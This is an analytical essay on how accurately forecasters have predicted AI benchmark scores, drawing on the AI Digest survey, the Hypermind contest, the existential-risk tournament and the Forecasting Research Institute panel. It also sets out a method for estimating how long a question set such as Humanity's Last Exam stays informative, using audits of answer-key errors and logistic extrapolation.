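The best figure for testing bias would be the median forecast a few days after a question opens. Metaculus scores forecasters at such a point, but most medians from that time are missing, and the early copies that survive are not a random sample. People may be more likely to share a forecast when a new model has put the benchmark in the news, which is also when forecasts are likely to be highest.

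The choice of questions can distort the record too. People write forecasting questions about benchmarks where they expect models to improve, and hardly anyone writes them about benchmarks where scores have been flat for years. People who later collect old forecasts also tend to remember the famous surprises. Both habits keep cases of slow progress out of the record, so forecasts that were too high are easier to miss.

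### The AI Digest survey of 2025 scores

A survey by AI Digest avoids some of these problems. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast year-end scores on five benchmarks, too early for anyone to copy the answers. Epoch AI analysed the results. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its AI newsletter, and they were not representative of the public. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

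The benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked, real software problems, and OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | 80% intervals that contained the result |
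|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | 76.5% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, and the forecasters' intervals support this. An 80% interval should contain the result four times in five, and the shares in the last column average 81%. But all the intervals for a benchmark were tested against the same result, so they don't amount to hundreds of independent successes.

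The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasts were too low. The few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts often cited the benchmark's difficulty and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected developers to train for a benchmark that they featured in their announcements, and expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%. The median forecast was too high, even though some respondents had started from an outdated best score of 55%, which should have lowered it. They had the old score because AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

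The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The starting point was also unreliable, because the 24% score for o3 came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's tests determined the final result, and its highest score for o3 is about 18.7%.

Other results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, doubling the forecasters' error. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters had predicted scores on a somewhat different test.

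### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

The belief that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress comes in large part from a 2021 contest that began when the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. Machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave estimates for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) wrote that progress on MATH was much faster than they had predicted.

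For June 2022, Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain some of the miss on MMLU but probably little of the miss on MATH.

The MATH result also shows how much a deadline can matter. The 50.3% score came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due. Had it come out a day later, the error would have been about +6 points instead of −37.6, because the previous best score was about 7%. The forecasters' estimate for June 2023 would still have been far too low, at 21% against a result of 69.6%.

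The contest also covered two benchmarks that people rarely mention. Scores on a video-recognition test rose somewhat faster than forecast, while scores on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. The Hypermind group's forecast covered the MATH result but missed badly on MMLU for a second time.

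In a larger exercise from 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These 38 cover three AI benchmarks and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, among other topics.

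| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score achieved | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score achieved | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Models did better than expected in all four cases. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

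The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast was that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

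QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, is harder to interpret than the table suggests. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score on its hard questions by 1 January 2025. The closing median of 36 forecasters was 80.6 and the result was 69.7, an error of +10.9. The tournament's forecasters answered in 2022, but people on Metaculus could revise their forecasts until the end, after seeing two more years of progress. Their median was still too high, perhaps because few developers were publishing QuALITY scores by then, in which case the best published score may have understated what models could do.

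### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In 2026 the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% and that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

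The score arrived about five years ahead of the forecast, but it is only five right answers out of 15, and the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The forecast for 2026 is still clearly too low, since the institute expects a result of at least 33%, but a few problems make a large difference on such a small set.

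The panel had a similar experience in spring 2026 with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

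The panel's median superforecaster also expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and human forecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a probable tie. The forecast was for AI to win, so it remains open. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment also objects that the institute's summary of the panel's views differs greatly from the institute's full report.

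### Too slow, about right or too fast

The record has 16 results that people forecast in advance, leaving out QuALITY, on which the two groups disagree. Seven come from the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, six of which were too low. The other nine are GPQA in two different years, HLE, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey and LiveCodeBench Pro. Seven of those nine forecasts were too low, although the errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath are so small that their direction means little.

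Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 13 of 16 results, which is the best evidence that they are biased in that direction. If the results were independent and the forecasters had no bias, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The errors on MATH and Cybench were also very large, and the Cybench error came from people who were unusually optimistic about AI. The same respondents underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

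But the results are not independent, so the 2% overstates the evidence. MATH and MMLU appear twice, and one wave of better language models explains most of the surprises from the early forecasts. Among the nine later results, a split of seven to two or more lopsided would happen by luck about 18% of the time. Dropping the two negligible errors leaves a split of five to two, which could easily happen by luck.

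The AI Digest survey is the main evidence that forecasters are about right. It had far more respondents than any of the Metaculus questions, and its intervals were well calibrated. The evidence is weaker because two of the five medians were more than 12 points too low, and one of the two closest medians came from combining forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

Forecasters who overestimated scores mostly did so in 2025. Every dated forecast for HLE was too high when compared with scores without tools, but the evidence of overestimation is much weaker if scores with tools count. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten members of the Harvard group gave a median of 94.2% for the year's best score, with a middle-half interval of 90.5% to 96.9%. The best score was 80.9%. The question was open for only eight days in February,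 so nobody could revise a forecast in response to later news. Two months earlier, five people on a similar Metaculus question had a median of 79.8%, which was almost exactly right.

### What separates the misses

Forecasts vary somewhat depending on who makes them. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. That gap may be closing or even reversing. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

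General optimism about AI does not seem to make forecasts much more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores on FrontierMath than those who expected them later. They were slightly less accurate across the benchmarks overall, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

How far ahead a forecast was made does not by itself explain its error. Forecasts made nine to twelve months ahead ranged from about 38 points too low, on MATH, to 26 points too high, on HLE. The longest forecasts tended to be too low. The Hypermind group's MATH forecasts were 37.6 points too low for 2022 and almost 49 points too low for 2023, and the tournament's forecasters, looking two or three years ahead, were too low on all four AI questions. These cases overlap so heavily that it is hard to tell whether distance itself was the cause.

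Whether the best score had just jumped seems to be a better guide to the direction of the error. In 2021, scores on MATH were stuck near 7%, and forecasters predicted a gain of about six points. In March 2025, the best HLE score had just risen from about 9% to 26.6%, and the first 14 forecasters on Metaculus expected 64.6%. The FrontierMath median went from too low to too high when o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. In each case forecasters seem to have expected the recent trend to continue. GPQA is an exception, because after o1's jump to 78% forecasters expected only another two or three points that year, and the best score rose by nearly ten. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence.

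Forecasts for the top of the scale erred more consistently and tended to be too early. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was 2 August 2025. Models reached 75% on SWE-bench Verified on 12 June, so the forecast was less than two months too late. The median in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was 21 September 2025, seven weeks after the median for 75%. The best score at the end of that year was still 80.9%, so this forecast was more than three months too early. The last problems left on a benchmark are usually the hardest, and some are faulty. All the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of its problems, which is below the bottom of the Harvard group's interval.

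## Estimating how long a new expert question set will stay informative

Forecasts of when models would reach the top of the scale tended to be too early, partly because forecasters did not know the highest achievable score. Anyone who publishes a new set of expert questions has the same problem when estimating how long it will separate good models from better ones. The record of GPQA and HLE suggests a way to make this estimate.

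1. Decide in advance what will count as the end of the set's useful life.
2. Estimate the ceiling by having experts check a sample of the official answers.
3. If the makers filtered the questions against current models, discount the first gains.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the remaining scores, and fix its top at the estimated ceiling.
5. Compare the result with how long similar sets lasted.
6. State a range of dates.

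HLE is a good worked example because several groups have checked its answers and its makers have scored models on it in much the same way for almost two years.

### When a set stops being useful

The end comes with saturation, when the leading models score closer together than the margin of error. If two models both score about p on n questions, the gap between them has to exceed

1.96 × √( 2p(1 − p)/n )

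before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (less than a 5% chance). For two models near 50% on HLE's 2,500 questions, that is 2.8 points. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions it is 9.8 points, and on a set of 43 problems it is 21. So GPQA Diamond was always a coarse instrument, good for telling generations of models apart but not close rivals. The formula is cautious, because it treats the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing them question by question can detect smaller gaps.

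It is easier to predict when the best score will come within about five points of the ceiling than when the top five models will have similar scores, which is hard to predict because it depends on how many companies catch up with the leader. If HLE's ceiling is around 80%, the margin of error just below it is about 2.4 points, so only two distinguishable improvements fit in the last five points.

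A fixed cut-off is simpler but can fail. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats a benchmark as no longer able to distinguish between models once scores pass 90%. That works for GPQA, but on a question set with an 80% ceiling, honest models might never reach 90%, even after the set had stopped distinguishing between them.

### Wrong official answers and the ceiling

The ceiling depends mainly on how many questions are faulty. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* lists three kinds of fault: ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, and a grader that rejects a right answer because of its format, such as "$4.00" where the key has "4". Each can lower a perfect test-taker's score.

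Phan and colleagues had experts from American research universities audit two samples of 300 HLE questions, and let the question writers reply to objections. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused problems. The second audit found a 15.4% disagreement rate, which is the basis for the usual estimate of an 85% ceiling on scores. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. Phan and colleagues note that this rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

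Outside checks have found more errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes when it tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post. FutureHouse published its findings on 23 July 2025. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, says that the company's agent and independent experts checked 321 text-only questions. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted the official answer to about 30% of them and supported about half. The answers to the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of the questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

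The makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% probably differ mostly because the two groups treated disputed questions differently. The makers consulted several reviewers and heard the writer's defence. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But a writer defending an answer is not neutral, so the true rate for these subjects is probably between the two figures.

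The largest check came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts and models examine all 2,500 questions. They found 668 sound as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, but others changed the answer itself. For example, the official answer to one medical question gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that causes a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye.

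They then ran models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 and 7.8 points. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, both models' gains imply that the changed questions make up about 26% of the set.

A perfect answerer would get some of those questions right, because some repairs only fixed notation and models had already answered between 8% and 20% of the questions correctly as published. That would put the ceiling above 74%, the score for missing all of them. But some of the 689 unsettled questions may also be faulty, which would lower the ceiling. Models also helped to propose and audit the repairs, so the new answers may be biased towards the answers models already give. Given this evidence, 80% is a reasonable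 assumption for the ceiling, with 74% and 85% as alternatives.

HLE's filter probably helped create the problem. It kept questions that models failed, and a model that answers correctly fails any question whose official answer is wrong. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 16%. Filtering against strong models therefore concentrates errors even when contributors are careful, and reviewers who spend five minutes on a question will not catch many of them.

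GPQA offers a better starting point for estimating the ceiling, because experts answered each other's questions. One of its creators writes that, even after allowing for their own clear mistakes, the experts agreed with only 74% of the official answers, so up to 26% of the full collection could be faulty (NYU). For the more carefully chosen Diamond subset, he puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100% and guesses that it is near the top of that range. The best model has since scored 96.4%, which supports his guess.

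This is not quite proof because, as the same post points out, a model can give the official answer to a faulty question if the fault is predictable. In one GPQA physics question, the wording and part of the correct option were wrong, but a physicist could still find the intended choice by ruling out the others. Models can therefore exceed the ceiling more easily on multiple-choice sets than on HLE, where most questions require an exact answer and offer no options to eliminate. Scores above the ceiling then show that a model is good at anticipating question writers' mistakes.

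Benchmark makers tend to underestimate their own errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of that mathematics benchmark the models of the time could solve, given that together they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. But its June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Not every error makes a problem unsolvable, but 10% was evidently not a cautious assumption.

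### The logistic curve

Scores cannot rise in a straight line for ever, because they run into the ceiling. A logistic curve allows for this. It is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, fastest when the score is halfway to the ceiling, and slowly again near the top. To fit one, you convert each score p, written as a fraction, into its log-odds:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each further step of 1 adds fewer points, which is how the formula represents the last questions being the hardest. If scores follow a logistic curve, their log-odds rise by the same amount every month, so two dated scores are enough to draw the line. With a ceiling c below 100%, the formula becomes

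L = ln( p / (c − p) )

and the rest of the method stays the same.

For HLE, the estimate uses the scores of o1 and GPT-5 on the full set without tools. The version of o1 that HLE's makers tested, dated 17 December 2024, scored 8.0%, which is −2.44 in log-odds. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on 7 August 2025, which is −1.08. The log-odds rose by 1.36 in 7.7 months, or about 0.18 a month. If that pace had continued, the best score would have been 44% at the end of 2025 and 84% on 24 November 2026, when the leader on Scale AI's board had 54.8%.

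| Method | 31 December 2025 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 44% | 84% |
| Logistic, ceiling 85% | 43% | 75% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 42% | 72% |
| Logistic, ceiling 74% | 42% | 67% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80%, starting from o3-mini | 38% | 63% |
| Straight line through o1 and GPT-5 | 36% | 60% |
| Actual best score, no tools | 38.3% | 54.8% |

The assumed ceiling makes little difference to the projection for the end of 2025, which is four to six points too high for any ceiling between 74% and 100%. A forecaster in August 2025 could therefore have paid little attention to wrong answers in the answer key and still come fairly close to the year-end score. The ceiling matters much more eleven months later, when the projections range over 17 points.

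A curve fitted to only two points is not very reliable. GPT-5's score has a margin of error of 1.7 points, which alone moves the November projection by about four points either way. The straight line did better than every logistic curve that started from o1, but that is weak evidence for using straight lines, which would put HLE scores above 100% in 2028. The example shows how the method works but is little evidence of how accurate it normally is.

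### Discounting the first gains

The row that starts from o3-mini discounts the first gains, because HLE's makers used o1 to filter the questions and o1 was therefore bound to score badly. o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from the end of January 2025, played no part in the filtering. Phan and colleagues report that it scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, while o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that gap is real progress, since o3-mini was much stronger in mathematics, but part of it is probably due to the filtering.

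Log-odds make this distortion worse because they stretch the bottom of the scale. Going from 4% to 8% raises the log-odds by 0.74, as much as going from 50% to 68%, but on HLE a model could make that gain partly by guessing better on the multiple-choice questions. With an 80% ceiling, leaving out o1 and drawing the line from o3-mini to GPT-5 lowers the pace from about 0.19 to 0.13 a month. The projection for the end of 2025 is then within a point of the result, and the one for November 2026 is eight points too high instead of 17.

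That choice benefits from hindsight, and it connects a text-only score to a full-set score. DeepSeek-R1 was also not used as a filter and scored only 8.5%, so a forecaster who started there would have drawn a much steeper line. A sensible rule for a filtered set is to ignore the models its makers used as filters, and to wait to forecast until the best score is well above chance.

Even the discounted curve overshot, because progress slowed. Assuming an 80% ceiling, HLE's log-odds rose about 0.20 a month between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 0.13 a month from then until Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026, and only 0.05 a month after that. The last figure may be a little low, since the leader on Scale AI's board could have earned its 54.8% some time before November. On a logistic curve, log-odds rise at a constant rate, but on HLE that rate fell by roughly three-quarters in a year.

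### Published extrapolations

Researchers who extrapolate benchmark scores run into the same difficulties. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks using models released up to December 2025. He tried a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped but bends earlier and flattens more gradually. He estimated both the shape and the height of the ceiling from the data, using a standard measure that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

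Estimating the ceiling from the data proved unreliable. For GPQA Diamond, Krakauer's best fit was a logistic curve that levels off at 92%. He published it in April 2026, two months after Google released a model that scored 95.45% in Vals AI's runs. He had only eight data points to estimate four parameters, and the Gompertz curve fitted almost exactly as well as the logistic. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the fitted ceiling was 104%, which is impossible. For MATH and for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the straight line fitted best, although a percentage score cannot keep rising in a straight line indefinitely.

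A curve fitted to scores that have just flattened will nearly always put the ceiling close to the latest score, because a pause and a limit look the same in the scores. It is better to estimate the ceiling first by checking a sample of the official answers for errors, which does not depend on the scores, and then use the scores only to estimate the pace of improvement.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) proposes a way of rating benchmarks that also looks ahead, but only by 30 days. It projects the average score of the listed models along its recent trend and measures how much room would be left:

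room left = max( 0, 1 − (average score + 30k) )

Here k is the average daily rise. A second measure records how much room for improvement there is now, giving more weight to the scores of stronger models. The projection covers only one month, yet the designers give it just 20% of the weight in the combined rating because short-term projections are uncertain. A projection over fifteen months from two scores should therefore have a very wide range.

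### How long earlier sets lasted

The curve should be checked against how long comparable question sets stayed useful. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the interviewer says a benchmark usually lasts a matter of months, and a really good one a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, gives GPQA as an example of one that lasted. It came out before models were trained to reason at length, and he thinks it was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, two years later.

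| Question set | First best score | Latest best score | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39%, November 2023 | 96.4% on Diamond, October 2026 | About two years |
| HLE, no tools | 8.0%, January 2025 | 54.8%, November 2026 | 22 months so far |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the tier and that Epoch AI then declared it saturated. That score comes from 43 problems in the corrected version, so it is not quite comparable with an earlier score on the original 50. Some of the rise must have come from repairing problems that no model could have solved as written.

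The best scores on GPQA and HLE have risen at almost the same average pace, about 0.11 a month in log-odds, without adjusting for any ceiling below 100%. At that pace, a set whose best score starts at 39% takes 24 months to reach 90%, almost exactly as long as GPQA took. One that starts at 8% takes about 42 months. A lower starting score therefore keeps a set informative for longer only if the pace is similar. The best score on Tier 4 started at about 5% but rose by nearly 0.5 a month, more than four times as fast.

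The difference may come from the subject. Developers had put great effort into mathematical reasoning by 2025, and a mathematics problem rarely depends on an obscure fact. GPQA and HLE mix reasoning with specialist knowledge, and longer thinking helps less with the knowledge. But these are only three sets, one of them still in use, so a new set could easily fall outside their range. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which asks an AI to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, fell far outside it. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, meant it to be very hard, but models could do most of it before release.

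### Turning the curve into a range

Assuming a ceiling of 80%, HLE's useful life without tools ends under the five-point rule when the best score reaches 75%. The log-odds at that point are 2.71. They were 0.78 in November 2026, so they still have to rise by 1.93.

| Pace assumed | Log-odds a month | HLE reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 0.19 | October 2027 |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | 0.10 | July 2028 |
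| February to November 2026 | 0.05 | Early 2030 |

Uncertainty about the ceiling widens the range of dates less than uncertainty about the pace does. If the question set stops being informative five points below the ceiling, the middle date moves to February 2028 for a ceiling of 74% and to November 2028 for a ceiling of 85%.

The lifespans of earlier sets suggest the near end of this range. If HLE stayed informative until July 2028, it would have lasted three and a half years, well beyond GPQA's two, and very few benchmarks last that long. Late 2027 to the end of 2028 is a fair central estimate, with early 2030 as a real possibility. Calvin Zhang forecast full marks by about March 2027. If that is read loosely as saturation, it would require a gain of about 0.46 a month from November, which is nine times HLE's recent pace but about the pace of models on FrontierMath Tier 4.

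These dates apply to scores without tools. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 64.7% with tools in April 2026, so HLE will probably stop separating models some time earlier when they can search the web.

### Design choices that lengthen a set's life

Checking the answers is the most dependable way to keep a question set informative for longer, because it raises the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. It is also expensive. According to the post on NYU's site, GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the author's salary. He paid experts almost $100 an hour, and each question took roughly two hours of their time, including the writing, two expert checks and three attempts by non-experts. That comes to just under $200 a question. Giving experts much more time would raise the total to the high six figures or beyond, and most people with deep expertise have good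 jobs and don't need the work.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to check a few hundred questions properly before adding thousands that nobody has time to verify. Even if every problem is well checked, a set of 43 can only distinguish models whose scores are very far apart.

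Removing questions that current models answer correctly lowers the first scores, but judging by HLE, some of that advantage disappears with the next model. This filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. GPQA's questions were filtered against people instead, which meant a higher starting score but fewer errors to correct later.

There is little statistical evidence on how a question set's design affects how long it stays informative. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that sets curated by experts resisted saturation better, and that private test questions and open-ended answers made little difference. But they warn that age confounds the comparison between human-written and synthetic sets, so the expert-written sets may have looked more durable because they were newer. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that keeping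 questions private doesn't help. Private questions are still worth having because they are the best way to detect a leak.

Another approach is to build a set that can get harder. Adamczewski looks for kinds of task where the same set-up works at any difficulty. MirrorCode's programs range from tiny utilities to software of about a hundred thousand lines, and could in principle include the largest projects ever written. Burnham suggests publishing a few sample questions early, from near the hard end of the planned set, so that if models solve them at once, the makers have lost weeks instead of a year.

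Benchmark makers can also go beyond text-only questions. In an example Epoch AI describes, its team laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture at a staff retreat, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models got about 40%, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. Makers can also set problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, may have no maximum score that anyone can reach.

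Makers can also get more out of a set after it saturates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes comparing models by the full record of how they worked through the questions, instead of by their scores. The method is calibrated on the records of reference models whose capability is already known, then estimates a new model's capability from its own records. This might distinguish two models that both score 96% on GPQA Diamond. However, a new model may be better than every reference model, and the estimate then has to extend beyond the calibration data. Developers also seldom publish the full records that the method needs.

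### How the estimate goes wrong

A new training method can abruptly speed up progress. Extrapolating from the months when MATH scores were stuck near 7% would have missed the jump to 50.3% in June 2022. Reasoning models produced similar jumps on several mathematics benchmarks in late 2024, according to Burnham, while GPQA scores rose sharply but still had some room to improve.

Such a change also weakens the comparison with earlier sets. Krakauer measured how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single underlying factor could explain. It explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on all of them. It explained 64% for models released from September 2024 onward. He had only four models in the later group and calls the finding provisional, but if it holds, progress on one set has become a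 poorer guide to progress on another.

Forecasters can also mistake the one-off gain from web search for a trend. A curve drawn in February 2025 from o1's unaided 8.0% to deep research's 26.6%, with an 80% ceiling, would have reached 75% by about the middle of the year. Corrections to the questions have a similar but smaller effect. Zhai and colleagues' corrections alone raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points, so a curve that joins scores from the original HLE to scores from the repaired one will overstate progress.

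Leaked questions can raise scores even faster, and they are harder to detect. The ceiling on scores offers some protection, because a model will lose marks wherever the key is wrong unless it has memorised the key. If a model scored 90% on the original HLE, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the answers.
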